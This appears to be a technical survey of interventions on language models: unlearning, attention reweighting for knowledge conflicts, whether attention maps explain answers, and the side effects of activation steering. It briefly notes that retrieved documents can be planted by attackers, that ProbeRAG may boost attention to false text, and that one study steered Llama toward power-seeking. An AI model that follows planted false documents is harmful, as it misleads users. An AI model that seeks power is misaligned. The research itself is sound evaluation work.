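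In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearning methods on hazardous biology. They found that gradient-ascent methods concentrated the probability for the answer's first token on very few tokens, some of them rare or irrelevant. The models therefore looked very certain but produced little of use.

Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, used gradient ascent for the opposite purpose, to make a model less certain about easy science questions. They trained a probe on that model's internal states and used it to estimate the original model's confidence. On hard questions, this probe was better calibrated than one trained without the artificial uncertainty. The two findings are probably compatible. Hager and colleagues used small updates and stopped early, which lowers the probability of the right answer without severely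 damaging the model. Longer training could concentrate the probability on a few arbitrary tokens.

A model can also choose "I don't know" for reasons other than lacking the answer. When Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions, models that had undergone unlearning by gradient ascent chose it often. They chose the fifth option about as often when it read "I like the weather in California". When the researchers shuffled the order of the options, a model trained with NPO picked "I don't know" 19 percent of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18 percent, both close to the 20 percent expected from guessing.

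Open questions allow a more direct test, which is to count how often a model answers with some form of "I don't know" and check whether it does so again when the question is repeated.

| Training | Declined at first (%) | Declined both times (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| RMU | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| RMU, then training to say "I don't know" | 63.4 | 26.2 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9 | 45.4 |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3 | 63.0 |

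The unlearning method RMU, used alone, removed much of the targeted knowledge, but the model almost never said that it didn't know the answer. Training on "I don't know" answers added refusals, but these often disappeared when the model was asked a second time. Gu and colleagues propose ReVa, which trains the model so that questions about the removed knowledge produce an internal state like the one it has when it declines to answer. This made the refusals more stable.

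A model can also refuse to answer questions about material it retains knowledge of. A model trained only to say "I don't know", without RMU first, declined fairly often but still got many of the multiple-choice questions on the same material right.

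## Measuring the effect on faithfulness

A test of context faithfulness compares the answer with the supplied text, while a test of explanation faithfulness checks an account of the answer. In this field that account is usually an attention map, which shows how a head divided its attention weights. The two properties need separate tests because a model can copy a date from a document while its attention map highlights a different sentence, or attend strongly to a document and still answer from memory.

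### A test with conflicting knowledge

A typical conflict prompt states that the capital of Norway is Madrid, then starts the same sentence again for the model to finish. "Madrid" means the model followed the text, and "Oslo" means it answered from memory. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) built six sets of such prompts, about capitals, athletes, authors, languages and companies, with three versions of each set. Gemma-2B gave the true answer 78.1 percent of the time when the prompt had no false statement, 11.3 percent when it had a single false sentence, and 0.2 percent when it had a paragraph of invented support for the false answer.

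Whether these scores are good or bad depends on which answer the tester counts as correct. A model that always copies its answer from the text gets a perfect score if the text's answer counts as correct, and zero if the text is false and only the true answer counts. The CounterFact results for PASTA and SEKA come from a test that counts only the text's answer as correct.

### Focus directions

*Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem, in which irrelevant documents distract the model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 59 percent of questions correctly when each question came with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer.

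The first experiment used the dataset's labels to identify the relevant document and increase attention to it. In each steered head, the intervention raised the document's attention mass $p$ to $p^{\tau}$, so with $\tau = 0.1$, 20 percent becomes 85 percent. Steering the 20 heads that normally attend most to the relevant document raised accuracy to 91.6 percent, higher than the 84.7 percent the model reached when it saw that document alone. Reducing attention to the document in the same heads lowered accuracy to as little as 32.0 percent, compared with 27.6 percent when the model saw only irrelevant documents.

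A deployed system has no such labels, so Zhu and colleagues trained two vectors per head, the focus directions $d_Q$ and $d_K$, to maximise attention to relevant text. At inference, the software adds them to every query and key:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(q_i + \alpha d_Q)\cdot(k_j + \alpha d_K)}{\sqrt d}.$$

If the software adds $d_K$ after position encoding, it has no effect, like any constant added to every key. The edit then affects attention only through $\alpha\, d_Q \cdot k_j/\sqrt d$, a bias that depends on each token's key, so the heads can distinguish relevant text only by its keys.

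Accuracy rose from 59.4 to 67.1 percent at $\alpha = 0.3$, a gain about a quarter as large as that from boosting the labelled document. Zhu and colleagues caution against comparing the two gains directly because some of the "irrelevant" documents also contain a reasonable answer. Most of the extra attention came from the attention sink, and attention to the irrelevant documents did not fall. At $\alpha = 1$, the heads attended to the most distracting document about as much as to the right one, and accuracy dropped to 45.8 percent.

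The benefit was small on a broader set of long-document tasks. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, the score for answering from retrieved documents rose from 57.7 to at most 58.8 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and fell from 63.0 to 62.1 percent at best in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Zhu and colleagues suggest that focus directions could also switch a model between memory and supplied text, but they did not test this on knowledge conflicts.

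### JUICE and the reason for running twice

JUICE, the method of Li, Chen and Tong, can push a model towards either source. It scales the outputs of a few heads rather than setting their attention weights.

Earlier work had divided heads into "memory heads" and "context heads" and removed one kind or the other. Li, Chen and Tong found that these roles change with the prompt. Removing one head in Gemma raised the probability of the answer given in the text by 0.13 when the prompt contained a single false sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 when the prompt contained a persuasive paragraph. Edits can also work against each other. When the prompt contained the paragraph, removing the three most helpful heads raised the probability of the true answer from 0.03 to 0.24, while removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

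JUICE therefore picks heads that help, or at least do no harm, in every type of conflict. It needs only four examples for this and typically keeps about five heads. The model then runs twice. The first run is normal, and the software saves each chosen head's output $o_h^{(1)}$. In the second run, it adds a multiple of the saved output to whatever the head now produces:

$$o_h \leftarrow o_h + \beta_h\, o_h^{(1)} .$$

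A simplified model with two heads shows why the saved output matters. In an ordinary run, the first head passes on information that lets the second copy a word from the text. Removing the first head makes the second retrieve a remembered fact instead. A method that removes both heads in a single run also deletes that fact. JUICE subtracts what the second head contributed in the ordinary run, the copied word, and leaves the remembered fact in place.

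The table shows the percentage of true answers, averaged over the six sets, when the aim was to resist false text. PH3 is the earlier method that removes heads, and here it used 200 examples to choose which ones to remove. JUNE is JUICE without the second run.

| Model and method | No false text | One false sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, unmodified | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
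| Gemma-2B, told to use its memory | 78.1 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
| Gemma-2B, PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2B, JUNE | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| Gemma-2B, JUICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, unmodified | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, PH3 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, JUNE | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, JUICE | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

JUICE almost cancels the effect of the false paragraph in Llama-2-7B and does no visible harm when there is no false text. The heads were chosen using only the questions about capitals, yet they also work for other kinds of fact. The second run helps most in Gemma, but each answer takes more compute. JUNE's fixed scaling could be built into the stored weights, but JUICE's edit could not, because it needs the output of an unedited run on the same prompt.

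In the opposite direction, JUICE raised the average rate of following the text from 45.0 to 66.2 percent in Gemma-2B and from 43.4 to 66.8 percent in Llama-3-8B. Much of the gain in Llama-3-8B came from one task, ending familiar proverbs with an unexpected word, where the score rose from 24.5 to 75.4 percent. NQ-Swap is closer to ordinary document use, since it replaces the answer in a real passage with another name. JUICE raised Llama-3-8B's score on NQ-Swap from 18.5 to 35.3 percent, but the score was 33.4 percent with just a plain instruction to rely on the passage.

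### Pictures that contradict memory

A picture can also conflict with memory. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave vision-language models pictures of implausible scenes and had them complete sentences about what was shown. When the sentence was about what a wolf was howling at, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78 percent without a picture and 17 percent with a picture of a wolf howling at the sun.

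The researchers found 20 heads that favoured the answer shown in the picture and 20 that favoured the answer the model remembered. At the last position of the prompt, they multiplied the picture-favouring heads' weights on image tokens by $1-\lambda$ and the memory-favouring heads' weights on text tokens by $1+\lambda$. They did not renormalise the weights, so within each head the edit has the same effect as scaling those tokens' value vectors for that position.

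The edit raised LLaVA-NeXT's "factual accuracy" from 27 to 74 percent, and reversing the edit lowered it to 16 percent. Gemma3-12B's accuracy peaked at 83 percent. Applying the same edit to 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect. Reducing the selected heads' attention to the picture left accuracy unchanged on a standard test of whether an object is present. These heads therefore seem to matter mainly when the picture conflicts with the model's memory.

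"Factual" here means the answer agrees with common knowledge. The picture shows a sun, so a user who asks what is in it would want the answer that this test counts as wrong. The rise to 74 percent is therefore a large loss of context faithfulness. This shift would help with a manipulated picture but harm a person describing an unusual scene.

### Training on attention to conflicting passages

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) trains models to attend to text that contradicts their memory. Its system, ProbeRAG, is for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. GPT-4o first splits the documents into single statements, and a small embedding model keeps those closest to the question. A probe then uses the language model's internal state for each statement to predict whether the statement conflicts with the model's memory. The software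 puts special markers around the conflicting statements.

Training adds a loss on the attention weights. If $S$ holds the tokens of the conflicting statements and $P$ is the set of pairs in which position $i$ can attend to a token $j$ in $S$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P} (1 - a_{ij}), \qquad L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{attn}},$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where "correct" means agreeing with the supplied text. ConFiQA contains passages with deliberately altered facts, and FaithEval contains conflicts in reasoning. CANOE is a rival method that trains with reinforcement learning.

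| Method | ConFiQA, one-step questions | ConFiQA, several altered facts | FaithEval | SQuAD with conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supplied text | 1.3 | 2.1 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Supplied text, no intervention | 49.0 | 22.5 | 53.1 | 46.0 |
| CANOE | 77.7 | 74.2 | 56.3 | 49.7 |
| ProbeRAG without attention training | 86.4 | 80.4 | 50.9 | 40.2 |
| ProbeRAG | 91.7 | 87.7 | 64.4 | 53.3 |

On ConFiQA, the other parts of the system account for most of the improvement, and attention training adds 5 to 7 points. Attention training matters more on FaithEval and SQuAD, where the system without it did worse than an unmodified model given the text. The results were similar for Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, except that Qwen3-8B scored lower on SQuAD with ProbeRAG (55.7 percent) than with AdaCAD (67.4 percent), which adjusts the output probabilities at run time and requires no training.

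As $\lambda$ increased, attention to the conflicting statements kept rising until it levelled off around 0.5, but accuracy peaked at a $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.3 and then fell. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* attributes the drop to the model neglecting the question and the rest of the text.

These results don't show which makes a model more faithful to its context, training or reweighting. JUICE and ProbeRAG used different models and tests, and ProbeRAG also cleans up the text before the model answers.

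### When the supplied text is wrong

ConFiQA's altered facts are false in the real world, so a model that scores 91.7 percent has repeated a falsehood in 91.7 percent of cases. Counting these answers as successes makes sense if the altered fact stands for news that appeared after training, but a retrieved document can also be outdated, mistaken or planted by an attacker.

ProbeRAG's design makes this risk worse. Its probe detects when a statement conflicts with the model's memory, but not which of the two is right. When a false document contradicts something the model knows, a probe that works correctly marks the false statement, and the trained model attends to it more. The main experiments include no case in which following the text would be wrong.

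JUICE has a setting for false text, but someone has to select it. The setting that protected Gemma from a false paragraph would also keep it from using a correct update. A fair evaluation of any of these methods would test true and false versions of each text, with the setting fixed throughout, on facts the model answers correctly from memory and facts it gets wrong. It could then report how often the method corrects a wrong answer and how often it replaces a right one.

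### Copying is easier to induce than recall

Errors of the second kind may be easier to cause than to prevent. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) used activation steering to push three small models both toward and away from copying. They wrote pairs of sentences containing the same false answer, one relevant to the question and one irrelevant. For example, Elkhorn Ridge is in Antarctica, but the relevant sentence places it in the Americas, and the irrelevant one mentions the Americas in connection with heirloom seeds. Subtracting the average internal state for the relevant sentences from the average for the irrelevant ones gives a vector $v$. Adding $\alpha v$ with a positive $\alpha$ should make the model treat the text as irrelevant and recall the true answer, while a negative $\alpha$ should make it copy the false one.

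Steering the model toward copying took a multiplier of −3, worked at the subject, the false answer or the last token of the prompt, and barely affected fluency. Steering it toward recall took a multiplier of +30, worked only at the tokens of the false answer, and sharply raised perplexity. When recall succeeded, later layers attended less to the false answer and more to the subject of the question. Steering toward recall at the last token reduced copying but did not bring back the remembered fact.

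"Easier" here means needing a smaller push and doing less damage, not succeeding more often. On one set of questions, steering Gemma2-2B towards recall produced the true answer in up to 66 percent of cases, while steering it towards copying produced the answer given in the text in up to 34 percent.

The experiment also favoured copying in some respects. The prompt told the models to copy the answer from the text if it was there and to use their own knowledge only if it was not, and Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that this may have shaped the result. The two directions also started from different texts, since shifting a model towards recall meant overcoming a confident false claim, whereas shifting it towards copying meant getting it to draw an answer from a vague sentence unrelated to the question. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and both effects were much weaker in the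 smallest.

JUICE's results show that a model can recall what it learned in training even when a persuasive paragraph contradicts it, but this takes a second run and carefully chosen attention heads. If the asymmetry holds in larger models, developers will find it easier to make a model follow a document than disregard one.

### Whether attention weights explain an answer

*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that developers still use attention maps to debug models. Researchers have disputed the maps' value as explanations since 2019, when Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace proposed that a faithful explanation must agree with other measures of importance and must be exclusive, meaning that a very different map should not lead to the same prediction. They found that attention often failed both tests. Exclusivity can fail when, for example, three tokens have the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1)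 and (0.5, 0.5). A head then outputs (0.5, 0.5) whether it divides its attention equally between the first two tokens or attends only to the third.

Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith tested how important tokens were by removing them. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), they found that removing tokens with high attention often changed little, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes caused complete failure.

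Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), they hold that attention is one plausible hypothesis and that the test should be whether the model could plausibly produce the alternative pattern. This is a fair objection to hand-constructed maps, since a trained model may never produce them, but it does not show that the original map is the right explanation.

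Much of this early evidence came from models that classify text, but newer work finds the same gap elsewhere. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies a transformer trained on a number theory problem, with inputs at numbered positions. Positions 11 and 13 received the most attention. When the researchers replaced the model's internal states one position at a time, position 31 had the largest effect on the output despite receiving almost no attention. Position 13 came second, and position 11 was not in the top ten. The attention map correctly pointed to prime-numbered positions but was wrong about which ones matter most.

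Depth is one reason for such errors. After several layers, the vector at a position contains information from many other tokens, so a weight on that position is no longer a weight on the original word. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) found that attention recovered the dependencies in its data much better in one-layer models than in deep ones. A common remedy, attention rollout, tracks information through the network by averaging each layer's attention table with the identity matrix, to account for the residual stream, and multiplying the results across layers. It still ignores value vectors and feed-forward layers.

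In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether moving attention changes predictions. They added a bias to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of four small models. At the strongest setting, measured attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24 percent. GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters did not improve, and OPT-1.3B improved at short distances but got worse at longer ones. A larger Llama model got worse, but that result comes from only two runs.

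They conclude that average attention describes what a model does without controlling it. Their evidence supports a narrower claim. The bias multiplies weights by 7.4 before renormalisation, so a rise of 16 to 24 percent is small, and they checked for this rise only in tokens five positions back. They also argue that attention does not predict which model finds facts best, because OPT-1.3B beat the smaller Llama model (84.0 against 58.5 percent at a distance of 80 tokens). But OPT's attention also fades less with distance, so this result is consistent with attention predicting which model does better.

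### A robot that acts differently while its attention map stays similar

Robot control provides the opposite case, in which behaviour changes but attention hardly does. In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. They noticed that information about the target object weakened in the last layers before the action. Their method mixes each late layer's update to the residual stream with a running average of the updates before it, without changing any parameters or editing the attention weights.

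The STAR experiment measured dependence on the object by covering it in the camera image and recording how much the internal state of the model $\pi_{0.5}$ changed. At layer 18, the relative change was 0.056 without STAR and 0.087 with it. Covering an equally large part of the background, or the same number of scattered pixels, had a smaller effect. The attention maps of the last layers nevertheless looked much the same with and without STAR, and the share of attention on the object stayed close to its original value.

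On tasks with altered goals, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 18.8 percent of attempts, up from 6.8 percent, but it did slightly worse on three of the other four kinds of task. Its average success rate rose from 48.2 to 50.1 percent. On a real robot, it succeeded 19 times out of 40, up from 17, which is too small a difference to be evidence of improvement.

An auditor who compared only the attention maps would have missed an intervention that nearly tripled the success rate on one kind of task. This doesn't show that attention is irrelevant to what the robot does, because STAR acts on what the layers add to the residual stream and so can change the action without changing attention much.

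### What an intervention proves that a map does not

An attention map shows the weights a model used to produce an answer, but not whether different weights would have changed it. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, one head gave the relevant document 29 percent of its attention when the answer was right and 11 percent when it was wrong. On its own, this could mean that the attention led to the right answer, or that the model found the answer in earlier layers and then attended to its source. Raising the attention in the selected heads raised accuracy, and lowering it reduced accuracy, which supports the first explanation.

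Interventions can also show that a particular attention map is useful. Ortu and colleagues blanked out the parts of each picture that received the most attention from the heads that favour answers based on the picture. Removing 10 to 30 percent of the image this way sharply increased the share of answers from memory, while removing random parts did little. Choosing the parts by gradients worked less well. In 20 pictures where software had outlined the unusual object, these heads in Gemma3 gave the object a median of 4.4 times as much attention as the background. The ratio was 1.7 for gradients and 0.9 for random heads. These maps are trustworthy because experiments first identified the heads and then confirmed that the regions affected the answers.

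Interventions can also mislead. Removing a head may change nothing because another head compensates, and it may alter what later heads do. A strong edit can change the answer just by damaging the model, which is why the random-head control matters. Boosting attention to a span also takes attention away from other tokens, and that loss may cause the effect. Repeating the test by scaling the span's values instead would help tell these explanations apart.

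### Why a trained map may not be the cause

Training a model to produce a chosen attention map makes the map weaker evidence of what information the model uses. The loss scores the attention weights directly, so the model can lower it without using the information in the passages they favor. Suppose training raises a head's attention to a passage from 10 to 90 percent, while the passage's value vectors, after the output projection, shrink from length 1 to length 0.05. The passage's contribution to the head's output falls from 0.10 to 0.045, even though the passage now receives most of the head's attention.

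ProbeRAG's loss depends only on the total attention that the marked tokens receive, so a head that puts all its attention on a marked full stop gets the same loss as one that puts it all on the name in the answer. The loss also can't reach zero for a longer statement. With 20 marked tokens, a later position can give them an average weight of at most 0.05, so the loss at that position never falls below 0.95 and training always pushes the model to attend to them more.

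The ordinary training loss pushes the model to give the answer in the text, and removing the attention training lowered accuracy, so the training probably helped the model use the passage. But it could have done so by changing the values or the feed-forward layers, with the new attention pattern only a by-product.

Two further tests would distinguish these cases. The first is to replace the name in the marked passage and check whether the answer changes to match, which shows whether the model uses the passage at all. The second is to keep the trained model but restore the original attention weights in the trained heads. If the model still follows the passage, the attention pattern learned in training is not the cause.

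## Finding damage to other abilities

An intervention can achieve its purpose and still make a model worse at something else, and tests of obedience or forgetting would not detect this damage. SpotLight's strongest settings produced replies that did not address the question, V-Simple lowered Llama's MMLU score by 8.5 points, and Attention Smoothing Unlearning made a model worse at the arithmetic in GSM8K.

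### A protocol for finding side effects

A tester should run the same prompts on the untouched model, with and without an added instruction asking for the wanted behaviour. If the instruction works as well as the intervention, there is little reason to accept any damage from the intervention. For attention reweighting, using the instruction alone is the same as a boost of 1, which leaves attention unchanged. A random change of the same size as the intervention shows how much damage any disturbance would do.

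The steering strength has to vary too, because what matters in practice is the damage at the weakest setting that produces the behaviour. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from double spacing to imitating Marie Curie. The behaviour usually peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance kept falling as strength increased. Relevance averaged 44.0 out of 100, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that got only a prompt. That average seems to include strengths that left almost no coherent text, so it probably overstates the damage at a well-chosen setting.

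One score for quality isn't enough. In tests by Guardieiro and colleagues, stronger activation steering mainly reduced fluency, whereas stronger SpotLight settings mainly reduced relevance.

The tests should cover tasks that seem unrelated to the intervention, because side effects are common and hard to guess. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each, one at a time, and scored every reply on 67 behaviours. They used six sets of prompts because some changes appear only in particular situations, such as a conversation with an angry customer. Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, while steering in random directions moved the scores by about 0.007.

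Comparing steering vectors beforehand can't replace these tests. The similarity between two vectors explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects. Side effects also often depend on which of the two vectors is applied, and similarity can't capture this because it is the same in both directions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

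With 67 measures and the usual 5 percent threshold, about three would look significant by chance, so Ong and colleagues apply a correction that limits the share of false positives.

Some inputs should require no change in the model's behavior. For a boosted system instruction, these are prompts in which the user asks for the same thing. For an inserted fact, they are questions about other subjects. If a prompt contains no marked span, a reweighting hook should reproduce the unmodified model's scores apart from rounding, and any larger difference points to a software error.

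On such inputs, counting changed answers reveals more than comparing averages. If, with random sampling switched off, 50 of 1,000 answers change from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only half a percentage point even though 95 answers have changed.

The test should also use the configuration that users will get. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) compares a new steering method with earlier ones. The methods did about equally well on MMLU when they steered only the last token of the prompt. When they steered every token, the earlier methods failed at their best settings, and the model wrote fragments of web addresses.

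### A suite with eleven measures of side effects

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) presents SteerScope, a test suite that combines eleven measures of side effects. The paper applies it to 23 methods: 19 kinds of activation steering, two kinds of prompt and two kinds of training. Each method had to make a model include a given concept in its replies. The full set had 500 concepts, and the models were Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, both from 2024.

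| Area | Measures |
|---|---|
| Language | Fluency |
| Abilities | Relevance to the question, instruction following (IFEval), knowledge (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE), easy mathematics problems (MATH) |
| Safety and reliability | Harmful requests answered, harmless requests refused, truthfulness, social bias in ambiguous questions, social bias in clear questions |

For each measure $j$, they compute how far the score worsened compared with the untouched model, as a share of the measure's range. The composite is the plain average,

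$$D = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} D_j ,$$

so a composite of 0.10 means that the measures worsened by a tenth of their range on average.

No activation-steering method made either model express the concepts more strongly than the main prompting baseline did without also causing more side effects. The most successful of them, A-PSR, is trained to imitate a prompt's effect by adding vectors in every layer. On the larger model, it raised concept expression by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with a composite side effect of 0.12. For methods with adjustable strength, side effects generally grew with the intended effect.

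Yang and colleagues checked whether this result depends on weighting the eleven measures equally. They drew a million random sets of weights and counted how often another method beat the prompt on both strength and side effects. This happened in less than 0.2 percent of cases when the weights were drawn uniformly. When a few measures received most of the weight, it happened in about 8 percent on the larger model and 11 percent on the smaller one.

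A developer who needs a stronger effect than the prompt can produce may still choose A-PSR and accept the damage. The composite can hide a severe loss on one measure, because a measure that fell from the top of its range to the bottom would add only 0.09 to the average. Developers should therefore read the eleven scores separately.

The wording of the prompt also matters. For the main baseline, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept. A second baseline used one fixed sentence telling the model to include the concept even if it made no sense. The table gives results for the larger model on English prompts, all on scales from 0 to 2.

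| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed sentence | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| LoRA (trained adapter) | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| DiffMean (difference of averages) | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

A-PSR kept the replies much more relevant than the fixed sentence did, at nearly the same strength. Beating a badly worded prompt is therefore only weak evidence for a method.

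Testing a method only on English prompts can make it look safer than it is. On the smaller model, Yang and colleagues also tested prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concept usually appeared about as strongly as in English, but relevance fell further for 11 of the 13 methods. For HyperSteer, the drop in relevance grew from 0.34 to 0.72.

None of SteerScope's 23 methods raises or lowers the attention weights of a chosen span. Its catalogue lists a related method, manifold-guided attention steering, but Yang and colleagues didn't test it. The finding about prompting therefore doesn't show whether PASTA, SpotLight or InstABoost is worth its side effects. The eleven measures could be applied to those methods too, since they need only the model's outputs, but success would have to be measured by how well the model follows the marked text instead of how well it expresses a concept.

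### How activation steering redirects attention

Activation steering can move attention away from the tokens a task depends on. The effect is easiest to derive when the software adds a vector $r$, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, to every query in a head. The score for token $j$ becomes

$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \delta_j, \qquad \delta_j = \frac{\lambda\, r\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}.$$

If $\delta_j$ is the same for every token, the softmax cancels it, just as it cancels a constant added to every key. If the shift differs between tokens, the ratio of two weights becomes

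$$\frac{a'_{ij}}{a'_{in}} = \frac{a_{ij}}{a_{in}}\; e^{\delta_j-\delta_n}, \qquad \delta_j-\delta_n = \frac{\lambda\, r\cdot(k_j-k_n)}{\sqrt d}.$$

Steering therefore redirects attention whenever the vector lines up with a difference between keys. For example, if three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, shifting them by −0.5, 0 and 0.5 reduces the first token's weight by about a quarter, from 0.665 to 0.506.

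*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, May 2026) presents this argument and a remedy based on it. The derivation leaves out position encoding. If the software adds the vector before RoPE, the shift also depends on the distance between the tokens, but an uneven shift redirects attention either way.

They measured the damage by how much attention a head's focus set lost, where the focus set is the smallest group of tokens that holds 80 percent of the head's attention. In prompts of about 250 tokens, the focus set typically had fewer than 30 tokens. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards seeking power while it worked on ordinary tasks, the focus set lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 31 percent of cases, counting each head at each generated token as one case.

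Blocking every shift would be the obvious remedy, but it removed most of the steering effect too. The redirected attention was partly how the steering worked. Key-orthogonal projection (SKOP) therefore blocks only the shifts from the focus set to the other tokens. It first runs the untouched model on 4,000 ordinary examples and collects the differences between the keys of focus tokens and those of other tokens. If the columns of $U$ are the directions that account for 90 percent of these differences, measured by their squared length, the new steering vector is

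$$\tilde r = (I - UU^\top)\, r .$$

The software uses $\tilde r$ in the 20 percent of heads where the original vector would most disturb the focus set, and keeps the original vector in the others. This reduced the share of cases with a loss of at least 10 points from 31 percent to 10 percent.

The next table shows what happened to the model's abilities. LoRA is an adapter trained to produce the same behaviours.

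| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Untouched | LoRA | Query steering | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking (1 to 4) | 1.83 | 2.31 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Truthful and informative answers (%) | 46.1 | 55.4 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Instruction following, IFBench (%) | 26.2 | 16.8 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
| Science questions, ARC (%) | 66.3 | 38.5 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| Common sense, HellaSwag (%) | 70.5 | 52.6 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
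| Arithmetic, GSM8K (%) | 75.2 | 29.0 | 22.5 | 66.6 |

The average of the four ability scores fell from 59.6 to 26.6 percent with ordinary query steering, but only to 55.5 percent with SKOP. The two methods produced the target behaviours about equally well. Arithmetic fell most under SKOP, by 8.6 points. The comparison somewhat disadvantages ordinary steering, because Luo and colleagues chose the strength that worked best for the target behaviour, without lowering it to protect other abilities.

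SKOP does less damage because of the direction of the part it removes from the vectors, not because it steers more weakly. In a further test, the original vectors in the same heads were shortened to the length they had after projection. The steering effect matched SKOP's, but the average for common sense and arithmetic was 36.4 percent, compared with 62.6 percent for SKOP.

The wrong answers fit this explanation. In one GSM8K problem, a pizza delivery costs \$15 and the task is to find the total with a tip. The steered model's answer was that the cost of the pizza was not provided. On 100 such problems, with steering strength fixed, the model's answer wrongly described information in the prompt as missing in 11 cases with ordinary steering, one with SKOP, and none without steering.

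SKOP also did less damage than query steering on long prompts. The unmodified model found a fact in 16,000 tokens of text 97.8 percent of the time, compared with 88.2 percent with SKOP and 72.6 percent with query steering.

These results apply only to vectors added to queries. Luo and colleagues leave steering the residual stream, which is more common, to later work. They also don't compare SKOP with a plain prompt, so it is unknown whether SKOP would change SteerScope's conclusion.

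A tester can check whether any intervention redirects attention by recording the focus set's attention mass before and after it. Only a few heads may be responsible for the change, and an average over heads may hide it, so Farahani and colleagues track the highest attention weight that any head gives to the tokens of interest.

### How inserting a fact redirects attention

Training can disturb attention even when it changes no attention parameters. The clearest case is knowledge editing. The ROME method treats one feed-forward layer as a lookup table. To insert the false fact that the Eiffel Tower is in New York, it searches for an output vector at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" that makes the model predict "New York". It then changes the layer's matrix so that the name produces that vector.

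Any vector that leads to "New York" scores well in the search, including one that later attention heads attend to in almost any context. These heads compute their keys from the residual stream, so a vector that matches their queries unusually strongly draws attention whenever the Eiffel Tower appears in the text. The model may then output "New York" when asked for the tower's colour. It may also place the Louvre in New York if the prompt mentions the edited fact first.

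Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, measured this with 1,683 separate edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On questions about other properties of the subject, the model preferred the true answer to the inserted one 79.7 percent of the time before editing and 11.9 percent after a ROME edit. On questions about similar subjects, such as the Louvre, the score stayed near 80 percent as long as the prompt didn't mention the edited subject, so a test with only those questions would have found almost no damage.

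The wrong answer became more probable the more the attention weights had changed. The correlation was 0.62 for other properties of the subject and 0.49 for similar subjects after a mention of the edited fact. The size of the change in the internal state correlated less strongly, at 0.31 and 0.01 respectively.

To test whether attention caused the errors, Wang and colleagues ran the edited model with the original attention weights restored in ten consecutive layers. This cut the probability of the inserted answer by 54 percent on one kind of question and 90 percent on the other. Their remedy, selective attention drift restriction (SADR), adds a penalty while ROME searches for its vector:

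$$L_{\text{SADR}} = \sum_{l}\sum_{h\in H_l} \mathrm{KL}\big(a_{l,h}\,\|\,a'_{l,h}\big).$$

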